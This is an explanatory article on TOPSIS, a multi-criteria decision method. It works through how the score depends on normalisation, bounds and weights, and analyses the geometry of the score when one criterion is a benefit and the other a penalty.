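# TOPSIS as a utility function: ranking options by distance from the best and worst points, and where it fails when one criterion is a penalty

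## Ranking options on several criteria at once

TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, ranks options on several measures at once. It gives each option a score between 0 and 1, which is high when the option is near an imaginary option with the best value on every measure and far from one with the worst value on every measure. Hwang and Yoon (1981) introduced the method in *Multiple Attribute Decision Making*. It belongs to the field of multi-criteria decision analysis. Zlaugotne and Gusca (2026) count more than 200 methods in this field in *Development in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Research*.

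### Options, criteria and dominance

An option is one of the things to rank, such as a flat to rent, a site for an airport or a candidate for a job. It is also called an "alternative" in the literature. A criterion is a measure of how well an option does. More is better on a benefit criterion, such as floor space, and less is better on a penalty criterion, such as rent. Most papers call a penalty criterion a "cost criterion", even when no money is involved. Morton (2017) points out in *Multiattribute value elicitation* that the people who face the decision have to negotiate the criteria, because an analyst cannot simply find them.

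The smallest case with a real conflict has one benefit and one penalty. Each option is then a benefit-penalty pair (b, p), where b and p both range from 0 to 1. It is often easier to replace the penalty with the penalty avoided, q = 1 − p, so that higher values are better on both criteria.

Suppose a tenant compares three flats: 50 square metres for £900 a month, 70 square metres for £1,300, and 48 square metres for £950. The tenant can rule out the third immediately because the first is larger and cheaper. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, the British Government Analysis Function tells analysts to check for dominance as soon as they have a table of how the options perform.

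The dominance check seldom leaves a single option. The second flat offers 20 more square metres than the first for £400 more, and dominance does not determine whether the extra space is worth the money. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, treats this as the normal situation, because once the dominated options are gone, any gain on one objective comes at the expense of another. Dominance also rules out fewer options as criteria are added. Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, observe that each extra criterion halves the share of the surrounding space that a given outcome dominates, from a quarter with two criteria to one sixty-fourth with six.

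The usual next step is to give each criterion a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. The result can depend entirely on the weights. *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS* (Shih, Shyur and Hu, 2026) gives an example with four options and four criteria, in which each option has the highest figure on a different criterion, so none dominates another. Any of the four options can win if all the weight is put on the criterion where it has the highest figure.

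A weight also has no meaning apart from the units. In a sum of raw figures, it must reflect both a criterion's importance and its scale of measurement, and Opricovic and Tzeng (2004), in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, consider such weights difficult to set when the units differ. Analysts therefore normalise the criteria first, rescaling them so that the numbers can be sensibly combined. If every criterion runs from 0 to 1, a weight refers to the whole range from worst to best. If that range changes, the same weight represents a different trade-off.

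### Value functions and expected-utility functions

A value function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. For a tenant who values a square metre at £20 a month, floor space minus one twentieth of the rent is a value function. The first flat gets 50 − 45 = 5 and the second gets 70 − 65 = 5, so the tenant is indifferent between them. If the tenant values a square metre at £25, the rent is divided by 25 instead, the numbers become 14 and 18, and the tenant prefers the larger flat.

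Both functions are additive, meaning each is a sum of terms, one for each criterion. For a benefit-penalty pair, the simplest additive value function is the net benefit, b − p.

Only the order of the numbers matters. De Neufville's *Evaluating and Choosing Preferred Projects* gives the example of x₁²x₂ and 2 log x₁ + log x₂, which rank all positive values the same way because the sum is the logarithm of the product. A formula that does not look like a sum may therefore describe preferences that have an additive value function, so a test for additivity has to examine the ranking rather than the formula.

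Keeney gives an expected-utility function two properties. First, it is higher for preferred outcomes, as a value function is. Second, under uncertainty, the best option is the one with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Many value functions lack the second property. For example, three outcomes (worst, middling and best) might have the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Squaring these gives 0, 0.25 and 1, which keeps the same order. A gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst has an average of 0.4 on both scales. Getting the middling outcome for certain therefore scores higher than the gamble on the original scale but lower on the squared one.

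To find out which scale fits a person, an analyst has to ask about gambles. Morton warns that many people find such questions confusing and irrelevant. Keeney had a better experience with a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The two penalties were the percentage of requested blood that the hospital did not have and the percentage of blood that expired before use. The nurse had no scientific training, but Keeney thought the procedure went smoothly and the resulting utility function represented her preferences reasonably well. A score from a ranking formula built without asking about gambles is at most a value function until somebody shows that it is also a utility function.

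### The axioms

An axiom in this field is a condition on a person's preferences or on a method's rankings. The completeness axiom requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Transitivity means that someone who prefers tea to coffee, and coffee to hot chocolate, also prefers tea to hot chocolate. Morton shows why a value function requires transitivity. If someone with those first two preferences instead preferred hot chocolate to tea, the drinks would need values x, y and z with x > y, y > z and z > x, and no such numbers exist. Conversely, if preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, some value function represents them.

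Combining several rankings into one can easily break transitivity. In de Neufville's example, three voters rank three candidates, and Left beats Centre, Centre beats Right, and Right beats Left, each by two votes to one. If three criteria replace the three voters, the rule "prefer whatever is better on most criteria" produces the same cycle. Sorting options by a single score avoids this within any one list.

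Monotonicity means that a person prefers an option more when it improves on one criterion and stays the same on the rest. A dominating option therefore ranks above the one it dominates, because a series of single improvements leads from one to the other. The axiom can fail for a raw measure, such as the amount of salt on food in de Neufville's example, where adding salt helps only up to a point. An analyst can usually fix this by measuring the distance from the right amount instead, which is a penalty criterion.

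Preferential independence means that the ranking of two options does not depend on the level of a criterion on which they are equal. Suppose a tenant is choosing between two flats equally far from the office, one with a parking space and one with a balcony. The tenant violates preferential independence if they would choose the parking space when both flats are far from the office but the balcony when both are close. With three or more criteria, an additive value function is guaranteed to exist if preferential independence holds for all the criteria and some technical conditions are met.

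With only two criteria it guarantees much less. If two options have the same penalty, monotonicity already puts the one with the larger benefit first, at any level of the penalty. An additive value function then needs a stronger condition, and Morton uses one known as the Reidemeister condition. In terms of flats, suppose that:

- going from 50 to 60 square metres is just worth a rise in rent from £800 to £1,000;
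- the same extra space is also just worth a rise from £1,500 to £1,650;
- going from 80 to 95 square metres is just worth the rise from £800 to £1,000.

The two rises in rent are then equal steps, since the same gain in space makes up for each. So going from 80 to 95 square metres must also be worth exactly the rise from £1,500 to £1,650. Real preferences need not follow this rule. Morton imagines a buyer who would use extra rooms for parties if the house were cheap. If it were expensive, the buyer would have no money left for parties, and the extra rooms would only mean more cleaning.

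Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the order of two options depend only on those two. If the tenant ranks the first flat above the second, taking a third flat off the market should not reverse that order. When adding or removing an option does change the order of two others, the change is called rank reversal.

### From one reference point to two

The idea of measuring options against a perfect one came from work on group decisions. Yu's 1973 paper *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* considers a group whose members each have their own utility function over the same decisions. The utopia point gives each member the most utility that any decision could give that member, and usually no decision reaches it. Yu defined the group regret of a decision as its distance from the utopia point and studied the decisions that minimize this regret.

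Yu and Leitmann applied the same scheme to one person with several criteria. The utopia point becomes the ideal point, which has the best attainable value on every criterion, and the feasible outcome nearest to it is the compromise solution. To calculate the distance, they raise the shortfall on each criterion to a power r of at least 1, add the results and take the r-th root. This gives the sum of the shortfalls when r = 1 and straight-line distance when r = 2. As r grows without limit, only the largest shortfall counts. Zeleny (1974), in *A concept of compromise solutions and the method of the displaced ideal*, worked on the same approach, and Opricovic and Tzeng credit Yu and Zeleny with founding it.

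Yu and Leitmann warned that changing the scale of a criterion has the same effect as changing its weight. They also thought the distance might impose too strong an assumption on people who have only partial views about trade-offs. Their compromise solutions satisfy a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Removing other options does not change the solution as long as the best value on every criterion stays the same. Removing an option that supplies one of those best values can therefore change the solution, even if that option is poor on every other criterion.

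Hwang and Yoon added the anti-ideal point, which has the worst value on every criterion. According to Opricovic and Tzeng, the chosen option should be nearest to the ideal and farthest from the anti-ideal. Both points are useful because the option nearest to the ideal may not be the one farthest from the anti-ideal. For example, suppose one option scores 0.9 on benefit and 0.2 on penalty avoided, and another scores 0.55 on both. The ideal point is (1, 1) and the anti-ideal point is (0, 0).

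| Option (b, q) | Distance from the ideal | Distance from the anti-ideal |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| (0.55, 0.55) | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The balanced option is nearer to the ideal, but the lopsided one is farther from the anti-ideal, so an analyst who picks one reference point also picks the winner, perhaps without noticing. In 1987, Yoon called this freedom undesirable because the method could produce conflicting rankings depending on the analyst's choices. Yoon proposed a broader rule of choice to reconcile them.

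TOPSIS combines the two distances into one score, the relative closeness C, which is the distance from the anti-ideal point divided by the sum of both distances. The analyst no longer has to choose a reference point, but the two distances can still rank the options differently. Opricovic and Tzeng correct an earlier textbook claim that the option nearest to the ideal is always the farthest from the anti-ideal. They also object that the formula has no parameter for the relative importance of the two distances.

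### How widely people use the method

TOPSIS is probably the second most popular method of multi-criteria decision analysis. Danielson (2026), in *Widely Used Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods*, ranked methods by web visibility, mentions by scholars, number of papers, citations of those papers, applications reported by academics, and use by companies and public bodies. The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which derives priorities from pairwise comparisons, came first on all six measures. TOPSIS came second overall, ahead of PROMÉTHÉE, which also compares options in pairs, and VIKOR, which ranks them by their shortfalls from the ideal point.

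In an earlier version of the survey, *Popularity of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods*, Danielson (2023) found 6,835 papers for AHP and over 4,900 for TOPSIS, with VIKOR third at about 1,500. Work on TOPSIS had about 150,000 citations. TOPSIS was also second on web presence, and Danielson mentions the many engineering and data science sites that explain it with Excel or Python.

The number of papers that use a method is not evidence that it is sound, since people may choose it because its name is familiar or because a colleague used it. Danielson describes the ranking as a map of visibility and adoption and says explicitly that it does not measure theoretical soundness. Danielson attributes the late rise in VIKOR's publication and citation counts to its name, because the method had existed since 1980 but got its present acronym only in 1998.

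## How TOPSIS computes its score

TOPSIS starts from a decision matrix, a table with a row for each option and a column for each criterion. The analyst also chooses a weight for each criterion and marks it as a benefit or a penalty. The rest is arithmetic, in six steps:

1. Normalise each column of the matrix, so that the units disappear.
2. Multiply every normalised figure r by the weight w of its criterion, which gives v = w × r.
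3. Write down the ideal point, which has the best v on every criterion, and the anti-ideal point, which has the worst.
4. Calculate each option's distance from the ideal point, D⁺, and from the anti-ideal point, D⁻.
5. Calculate the relative closeness, C = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻).
6. Rank the options from the highest C to the lowest.

Both are straight-line, or Euclidean, distances. For an option with weighted figures v₁ to vₙ and an ideal point with coordinates v₁⁺ to vₙ⁺, the first distance is

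D⁺ = √[(v₁ − v₁⁺)² + … + (vₙ − vₙ⁺)²]

and D⁻ has the same form, with the coordinates of the anti-ideal point.

An option at the ideal point has D⁺ = 0 and scores 1. An option at the anti-ideal point scores 0, and one equally far from both scores 1/2. These values are a quick check on any formula or spreadsheet. For example, *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) prints D⁺ in the numerator by mistake, which would give the ideal point a score of 0.

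With a single criterion, C is the option's position between worst and best, because the two distances always add up to the length of the range. With more criteria, an option can lie off the line between the two reference points, so the sum of the distances can vary from option to option.

Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling every weight doubles both distances and leaves C unchanged. Opricovic and Tzeng make the weights add up to 1, while *Towards Explainable TOPSIS* (Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski, 2023) uses 0.5, 0.6 and 1 in its example.

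The weights have a stronger effect than their size suggests, because step 2 applies them before step 4 squares the differences. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, two equal differences count as 0.49 and 0.09 under the square root, a ratio of more than five to one. *An in-depth review of theory of the TOPSIS method* (Çelikbilek and Tüysüz, 2020) describes a widely used variant that Deng, Yeh and Willis proposed in 2000. It multiplies each squared difference by its weight, so the ratio stays at seven to three.

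### Penalty criteria

The lowest figure is best on a penalty criterion, so in step 3 the ideal point has the largest v on each benefit criterion and the smallest v on each penalty criterion. The anti-ideal point has the opposite. For the tenant's first two flats, the ideal point is an imaginary flat of 70 square metres at £900, and the anti-ideal point is one of 50 square metres at £1,300.

Alternatively, the analyst can first replace the penalty, p, with the penalty avoided, q, and treat q as a benefit. The distances are the same because two options differ by the same amount on q as on p.

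An analyst should use only one of these two methods, because using both reverses the criterion twice. The algorithm that Shih and colleagues print uses both. It normalises a penalty as 1 − x/max, which already reverses it, and then takes the smallest result as the ideal. Anyone who follows it literally would give a perfect score of 1 to an option with the largest benefit and the largest penalty.

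Some analysts take the reciprocal of a penalty, 1/x, so that higher values are better. In *Basic Principles and Techniques of Normalization of Multidimensional Data*, Mukhametzyanov objects that this distorts the differences between options. For example, rents of £500, £1,000 and £1,500 are equally spaced, but the gap between the first two reciprocals is three times the gap between the last two.

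### Three ways to normalise

Hwang and Yoon's original method uses vector normalisation, and textbooks such as *Chapter 7 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) still teach it. Maximum and min-max normalisation are common alternatives. In the table, x is an option's figure on one criterion, and x₁ to xₘ are the figures of all m options on that criterion.

| Normalisation | Formula | What the result measures |
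|---|---|---|
| Vector | x / √(x₁² + … + xₘ²) | Size relative to the typical (root mean square) figure |
| Maximum | x / max | Share of the largest figure |
| Min-max | (x − min) / (max − min) | Position between the smallest and largest figures |

Vector and maximum normalisation keep zero at zero and preserve the ratios between values, so a flat twice as large as another still gets twice the value for size. Min-max normalisation loses those ratios, since the smallest flat gets 0 however large it is, but it gives every criterion the same range, from 0 to 1.

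All three normalisations preserve the relative size of the gaps within a criterion. If three flats have 50, 60 and 80 square metres, the second gap is twice the first both before and after normalisation. Mukhametzyanov treats this as the main property of linear normalisation. The methods differ in how large the gaps on one criterion become compared with the gaps on another.

In TOPSIS, the choice of normalisation affects only how the criteria compare with one another. Each normalisation formula has the form (x − a)/k. Subtracting a moves the options and both reference points by the same amount, so the distances do not change. Dividing by k has the same effect as dividing the criterion's weight w by k. The effective weight is therefore w/k, so choosing a normalisation also adjusts the weights.

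The adjustment can be large. In one of Mukhametzyanov's examples, eight options have values from 71 to 85 on the first criterion and from 1,056 to 2,680 on the fourth. The fourth criterion's range is 3.7 times as wide as the first's after maximum normalisation, and 5.5 times as wide after vector normalisation. Min-max normalisation makes the two ranges equal. None of these ratios comes from a judgement about how important the criteria are.

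### Adding a constant to a criterion

Changing units often only multiplies the figures, as when metres become kilometres, and the multiplier cancels in all three formulas. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also adds a constant. Opricovic and Tzeng use this conversion to show that vector-normalised values can depend on the unit, while min-max values do not.

Adding a constant c to every figure leaves the gaps between them unchanged, but vector normalisation divides those gaps by √[(x₁ + c)² + … + (xₘ + c)²], which depends on c. Min-max normalisation divides by (max + c) − (min + c), so c cancels there as well as in the numerator. Maximum normalisation has the same weakness as vector normalisation, since it divides by max + c.

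This can change the winner. Suppose a traveller gives equal weight to warmth and price and compares two resorts, one at 25 °C for £700 a week and the other at 15 °C for £500. In Fahrenheit the temperatures are 77 and 59. Vector normalisation gives these results:

| Unit | Gap in temperature | Gap in price | C, warm resort | C, cheap resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 0.343 | 0.232 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
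| Fahrenheit | 0.186 | 0.232 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The traveller chooses the warm resort if temperatures are in Celsius and the cheap one if they are in Fahrenheit, because switching to Fahrenheit cuts the effective weight of temperature by nearly half.

The problem affects any criterion on an interval scale, whose zero is arbitrary. Pavličić (2001), in *Normalisation Affects The Results of MADM Methods*, found that the results can also depend on the type of Likert scale used for qualitative judgements. For example, scoring answers from 0 to 4 instead of from 1 to 5 subtracts 1 from every answer.

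### When all options are equal on a criterion

Min-max normalisation is undefined when every option has the same value on a criterion, because max − min is then zero. Software therefore needs a fallback value, and daltoolbox, a general data analysis package, uses zero.

The zeros don't affect the ranking if the analyst takes the ideal and anti-ideal points from the normalised column. Both points are then 0 on that criterion, and it drops out of the distances. But if the program assumes that the ideal point is always 1, every option appears to have the worst possible figure, and the ranking can change unless the analyst leaves the criterion out. An example is the earlier pair of options that the two distances ranked differently, with (b, q) of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.55). With equal weights, they score 0.533 and 0.550, so the balanced option ranks first. With an extra column of zeros and an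 ideal value of 1, the scores become 0.418 and 0.396, and the lopsided option ranks first.

### Observed and fixed bounds

The best and worst values on a criterion can be observed bounds, which are the best and worst values among the options at hand, or fixed bounds, which the analyst sets in advance. The Government Analysis Function calls a scale with observed bounds a local scale and one with fixed bounds a global scale.

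*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) compares the two for three televisions that cost $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200. The fixed bounds are the prices that the buyer thinks deserve 10 points ($4,000) and 0 points ($6,000).

| Price | Points with observed bounds | Points with fixed bounds |
|---|---|---|
| $5,050 | 10 | 4.75 |
| $5,075 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| $5,200 | 0 | 4 |

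When the bounds are the best and worst values observed among the options, a difference of $150 fills the whole scale. Monat illustrates the effect with three cars priced from $15,900 to $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, is no better than either rival on any other criterion, but it wins a weighted sum because of a $200 price difference. TOPSIS also ranks the Cavalier first when it uses the same normalised figures and weights, with a score of 0.80 against 0.20 for the most expensive car, an Accord.

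In theory, the buyer could correct for this by lowering the weight on price to match its narrow range, but in the experiments Monat reviews, people usually adjusted their weights far too little. On an index where 1 is a full adjustment and 0 is none, the average was 0.34 in two of the studies.

The loss of information is greatest when there are only two options and two criteria. Unless one option dominates the other, each is best on one criterion and worst on the other. With equal weights and min-max normalisation using the observed bounds, TOPSIS then gives both options a score of 1/2, however large or small the differences between them are.

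Fixing the bounds takes two changes to the original method, because the options being ranked affect both the normalisation and the reference points. If an analyst fixes the ideal and anti-ideal points but keeps vector normalisation, the denominator still depends on every option in the list. Costa and colleagues therefore describe a revised procedure that uses the same fixed bounds for both. Min-max normalisation suits this procedure well. Once every criterion is expressed so that higher values are better, the anti-ideal point is 0 on each criterion and, as *Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS* (2025) notes, the coordinates of the ideal point are the weights.

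With fixed bounds and fixed weights, an option's score depends only on its own figures. C is then a function of b and p, so it can be drawn as a surface and tested as a utility function. If the bounds are instead taken from the options being compared, the same option can get a different score when the other options change, which is also how many rank reversals arise. The drawback of fixed bounds is that somebody has to choose them.

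### Four options on fixed bounds

A small example with one benefit and one penalty shows the whole calculation. Both criteria have fixed bounds of 0 and 1, and each has a weight of 0.5. The four options, written as benefit-penalty pairs (b, p), are:

- N (0, 0), which does nothing, so it brings no benefit and no penalty;
- A (0.8, 0.5);
- B (0.5, 0.2);
- M (1, 1), which has the maximum benefit and the maximum penalty.

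Take option A. Min-max normalisation leaves its figures as they are, since (0.8 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.8 and (0.5 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.5. Multiplying by the weights gives v = (0.40, 0.25). The ideal point has the full benefit and no penalty, so its weighted coordinates are (0.5, 0). The anti-ideal point has the ends swapped, at (0, 0.5). The distances are

D⁺ = √[(0.40 − 0.50)² + (0.25 − 0)²] = √(0.0100 + 0.0625) = 0.269

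D⁻ = √[(0.40 − 0)² + (0.25 − 0.50)²] = √(0.1600 + 0.0625) = 0.472

and the score is C = 0.472 / (0.269 + 0.472) = 0.637.

The same steps give the other scores:

| Option (b, p) | Weighted figures | D⁺ | D⁻ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| A (0.8, 0.5) | (0.40, 0.25) | 0.269 | 0.472 | 0.637 |
| B (0.5, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.10) | 0.269 | 0.472 | 0.637 |
| M (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

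Since the weights are equal, an analyst can leave them out. This doubles every distance, to 0.539 and 0.943 for A, but doesn't change the scores.

A and B tie because they have the same two shortfalls from the ideal, with the criteria swapped. A falls short by 0.2 on benefit and 0.5 on penalty, and B by 0.5 on benefit and 0.2 on penalty. N and M tie because each has the best value on one criterion and the worst on the other.

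Observed bounds would give the same scores for these four options, because N and M supply the values 0 and 1 on both criteria. Without N and M, A and B would each drop to 0.5 with observed bounds but stay at 0.637 with fixed bounds.

Vector normalisation breaks both ties. It divides the benefits by 1.375 and the penalties by 1.136, which makes the penalty's effective weight 21% larger than the benefit's. B then scores 0.662, A 0.611, N 0.548 and M 0.452.

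An analyst may get either ranking without choosing it, because software packages have different defaults. A library on the Python Package Index (PyPI) uses min-max normalisation for TOPSIS by default. The Julia library described in jbytecode's *Normalization Methods for MCDM* uses vector normalisation.

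## The shape of the score over a benefit and a penalty

With fixed bounds of 0 and 1 and equal weights, the TOPSIS score of a benefit-penalty pair depends only on b and p. The ideal point is (1, 0) and the anti-ideal point is (0, 1). The distances from them are

D⁺ = √[(1 − b)² + p²]

D⁻ = √[b² + (1 − p)²]

and the score is C = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻).

Inside the square where b and p both run from 0 to 1, C rises with b and falls with p. This is because C = 1 / (1 + D⁺/D⁻), which rises when the ratio D⁺/D⁻ falls. If b increases and p stays the same, b² grows and (1 − b)² shrinks, so D⁻ grows, D⁺ shrinks and the ratio falls. If p increases instead, D⁺ grows and D⁻ shrinks, so the ratio rises. An option that dominates another therefore always scores higher.

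The proof depends on the bounds because (1 − b)² increases once b exceeds 1. Suppose an analyst sets the upper bound too low and an option has a benefit of 1.5 and no penalty. Its distances are D⁺ = 0.5 and D⁻ = 1.80, so it scores 0.78, while an option with a benefit of 1 and no penalty scores 1.

### The score and the net benefit

Subtracting one squared distance from the other removes all the squares of b and p:

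(D⁻)² − (D⁺)² = b² + (1 − p)² − (1 − b)² − p² = 2(b − p)

D⁻ is therefore larger than D⁺, and C exceeds 1/2, exactly when b is larger than p, which means the net benefit is positive. The midline, where C = 1/2, is the straight line b = p from (0, 0), the option of doing nothing, to (1, 1).

The same identity gives a second formula for the score. The left side factors into (D⁻ − D⁺)(D⁻ + D⁺), and C − 1/2 equals (D⁻ − D⁺) divided by twice the sum of the distances. Together these give

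C = 1/2 + (b − p) / (D⁺ + D⁻)²

For the option (0.8, 0.5) from the earlier example, the net benefit is 0.3 and the distances add up to 1.482, which squared is 2.196, so C = 0.5 + 0.3/2.196 = 0.637, as before.

TOPSIS would rank options by net benefit if the sum of the distances were constant, but the sum varies. It is smallest, at √2, for options on the straight line between the two reference points, where b + p = 1, and largest, at 2, for (0, 0) and (1, 1). One unit of net benefit therefore moves the score away from 1/2 by half a unit on that line, and by as little as a quarter of a unit near those two corners.

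This variation appears in *VISTA*, where Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski compared eight ranking methods on two benefit criteria. They took the centre of the square as a reference option and marked every other point as better, worse, tied or incomparable. For TOPSIS, they counted scores within 0.05 of each other as tied. With fixed min-max bounds, the tied options form a straight band along the midline that widens away from the centre. By the formula above, the band reaches a net benefit of 0.10 on either side at the centre and about 0.17 at the edges of the square. With the normalisation in a standard software library, the band also bends towards the ideal point.

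### Curves of equal score

All options with the same score have the same ratio of distances, D⁻/D⁺ = C/(1 − C). It is a classical result in geometry that the points whose distances from two fixed points have a constant ratio lie on a circle, unless the ratio is 1, when they lie on a straight line. For a score c other than 1/2, the circle has its centre at

b = c²/(2c − 1), p = 1 − c²/(2c − 1)

and its radius is √2 · c(1 − c)/|2c − 1|.

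| Score | Centre (b, p) | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (1.01, −0.01) | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | (1.80, −0.80) | 1.70 |
| 0.4 | (−0.80, 1.80) | 1.70 |
| 0.1 | (−0.01, 1.01) | 0.16 |

The circles shrink around the ideal point as the score approaches 1 and around the anti-ideal point as it approaches 0. Near the midline they are so large that they look almost straight. Their centres lie outside the square, just beyond the reference point for small circles and far beyond it for large ones, so only an arc of each circle falls inside.

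The arc for a score of 0.6 runs from (0.30, 0) through (0.6, 0.4) to (1, 0.70). An option in the middle of the arc needs a net benefit of 0.2 to score 0.6, while an option at either end needs 0.3. The arc for 0.4 runs from (0, 0.30) through (0.4, 0.6) to (0.70, 1). It mirrors the 0.6 arc across the midline, because swapping b and p swaps the two distances and turns a score of C into 1 − C.

The two arcs bend in opposite directions, so a compromise between two options with the same score can score higher or lower than both. The option halfway between the ends of the 0.6 arc scores 0.65, while the option halfway between the ends of the 0.4 arc scores 0.35.

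The slope of a curve is the exchange rate between the criteria. With equal weights, the rate is one to one on the midline and on the line between the reference points, but varies elsewhere. At (1, 0.8), a small increase in benefit offsets an increase in penalty two-thirds as large, while at (0.8, 1), on the other side of the midline, it offsets one that is 1.5 times as large.

### Mean and spread

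The bending arises because both distances depend only on the mean and standard deviation of an option's criteria, after each criterion is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 with 1 as the best value. *MSD-space* (Susmaga, Szczęch and colleagues, 2023) shows this result. The standard deviation measures how far the values spread around their mean.

A pair has only two such values, b and the penalty avoided, q = 1 − p. Their mean is M = (b + q)/2 = (1 + b − p)/2, so it is the net benefit on another scale. Their standard deviation, SD, is half the difference between b and q. The distances are then

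(D⁻)² = 2(M² + SD²)

(D⁺)² = 2[(1 − M)² + SD²]

The first equation is the textbook rule that the average of some squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. The second applies the same rule to the shortfalls 1 − b and 1 − q, which have a mean of 1 − M and the same spread. With n criteria, the factor 2 becomes n. It cancels in the score, so the result holds for any number of criteria:

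C = √(M² + SD²) / [√(M² + SD²) + √((1 − M)² + SD²)]

If two options have the same mean, the one with more spread has a larger SD² term in both squared distances. The increase is the same for both, so it lengthens the shorter distance proportionally more. The ratio of the distances therefore moves closer to 1 and the score moves closer to 1/2, which lowers the score of an option above the midline and raises the score of one below it.

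| Option (b, p) | Net benefit | M | SD | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.560 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 |
| (0.8, 1) | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.440 |

An even profile, with b close to q, therefore scores higher than an uneven one when the benefit exceeds the penalty. The reverse is true when the penalty exceeds the benefit. In the last two rows, the option with the maximum penalty gets the higher score.

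When two options have the same mean, ranking only by nearness to the ideal point always puts the more even one first, while ranking only by distance from the anti-ideal point always puts the more uneven one first. The combined score ranks the more even option first above the midline and the more uneven option first below it.

At a given net benefit, spread can change the score by at most about 0.059, and this maximum occurs when the net benefit is close to 0.47 or −0.47. TOPSIS with equal weights and fixed bounds can therefore disagree with a ranking by net benefit only when two options differ by less than 0.12 in net benefit and lie on the same side of the midline.

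Susmaga and Szczech, in *Visualizing the Inner-Workings of TOPSIS*, give an example with three criteria where a change in spread alone raises the score. An option has rescaled values of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.85. Raising the first to 0.60 and lowering the last to 0.75 keeps the mean at 0.70 but reduces the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.07. The score rises from 0.682 to 0.695.

The decomposition also shows how much information the score discards when there are many criteria. In *Towards Explainable TOPSIS*, Susmaga and colleagues compare 15 students by their grades in maths, biology and art. One has rescaled grades of 0.59, 0.49 and 0.82, and another has 0.71, 0.77 and 0.44. With equal weights, both score 0.63 because their grades have the same mean (0.64) and standard deviation (0.14). Art is the first student's best subject and the second's worst, but this affects the ranking only if the weights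 differ.

### Weights enter squared

Susmaga and colleagues extend the result to unequal weights. They weight the criteria and draw a straight line from the anti-ideal point to the ideal point. An option's position along the line replaces the mean, and its distance from the line replaces the standard deviation.

They then rank the students again with weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 1. On the scale they use, the ideal point is at 0.70 on the line, so the midpoint is 0.35. Two groups of three students show the effect of spread on each side of it:

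| Position along the line | Distance from the line | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

An option's position along the line, as a share of the line's length, is the sum of w²u divided by the sum of w², where u is a rescaled value and w is its weight. The weights are squared because each one enters twice, once when the analyst multiplies the criteria by their weights and again because the line points more towards the heavily weighted criteria. The position therefore differs from the weighted average that the stated weights would give.

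For the students, art has 48% of the total weight, but 62% once the weights are squared. One student has rescaled grades of 0.94 in maths, 0.81 in biology and 0.28 in art, and another has about 0.5 in all three. A weighted average puts the first student ahead, 0.59 to 0.50, but TOPSIS gives both a score of 0.50.

The effect on a benefit-penalty pair follows from the difference of the squared distances. With a weight of w₁ on the benefit and w₂ on the penalty,

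(D⁻)² − (D⁺)² = w₁²(2b − 1) − w₂²(2p − 1)

The midline is now w₁²(b − 1/2) = w₂²(p − 1/2). It still passes through the centre of the square, but its slope is the ratio of the squared weights. If the analyst gives the benefit twice the weight of the penalty, the exchange rate at the centre is 4 to 1. Raising the benefit from 0.5 to 0.6 makes up for a rise in penalty from 0.5 to 0.9, since (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.9) both score 1/2. Under a weighted sum with the same weights, the same gain in benefit would make up for a rise in penalty only to 0.7.

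The tilt also changes the score for doing nothing. With weights of 2 and 1, the option (0, 0) is 2 from the ideal point and 1 from the anti-ideal, so it scores 1/3 instead of 1/2. The option (1, 1) scores 2/3. With unequal weights, a score above 1/2 no longer guarantees that the benefit exceeds the penalty.

Users can easily miss this because many people think of weights as exchange rates. Ciardiello and Genovese (2023), in *A comparison between TOPSIS and SAW methods*, describe the weights as trade-offs when they introduce both TOPSIS and simple additive weighting (SAW), the standard weighted sum. That description is exact for SAW, where weights of 2 and 1 mean an exchange rate of 2 to 1 everywhere. To get the same rate at the centre with TOPSIS, an analyst has to enter the square roots of those weights, about 1.41 and 1. The variant by Deng, Yeh and Willis gives that rate at the centre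 with weights of 2 and 1.

### Letting the user control the effect of spread

Standard TOPSIS has no setting for how much spread should count. Susmaga and Szczęch proposed one in *Elliptic Generalizations of TOPSIS* (2023) and developed it in *Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS* (2025). They add a positive number ε that stretches the curves of equal score in the direction of the standard deviation, which is the same as replacing SD with SD/ε in the formula for C. The larger ε is, the less spread counts, and ε = 1 gives the ordinary score.

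They call the new scores "elliptic". The name is accurate for the combined score, though they think it inexact because they do not regard that score's ordinary curves as circles. Those curves are arcs of circles on a graph of mean against standard deviation too, so stretching them produces arcs of ellipses. The 2023 equation is the one to use for drawing them, since the 2025 version has a sign error in one factor.

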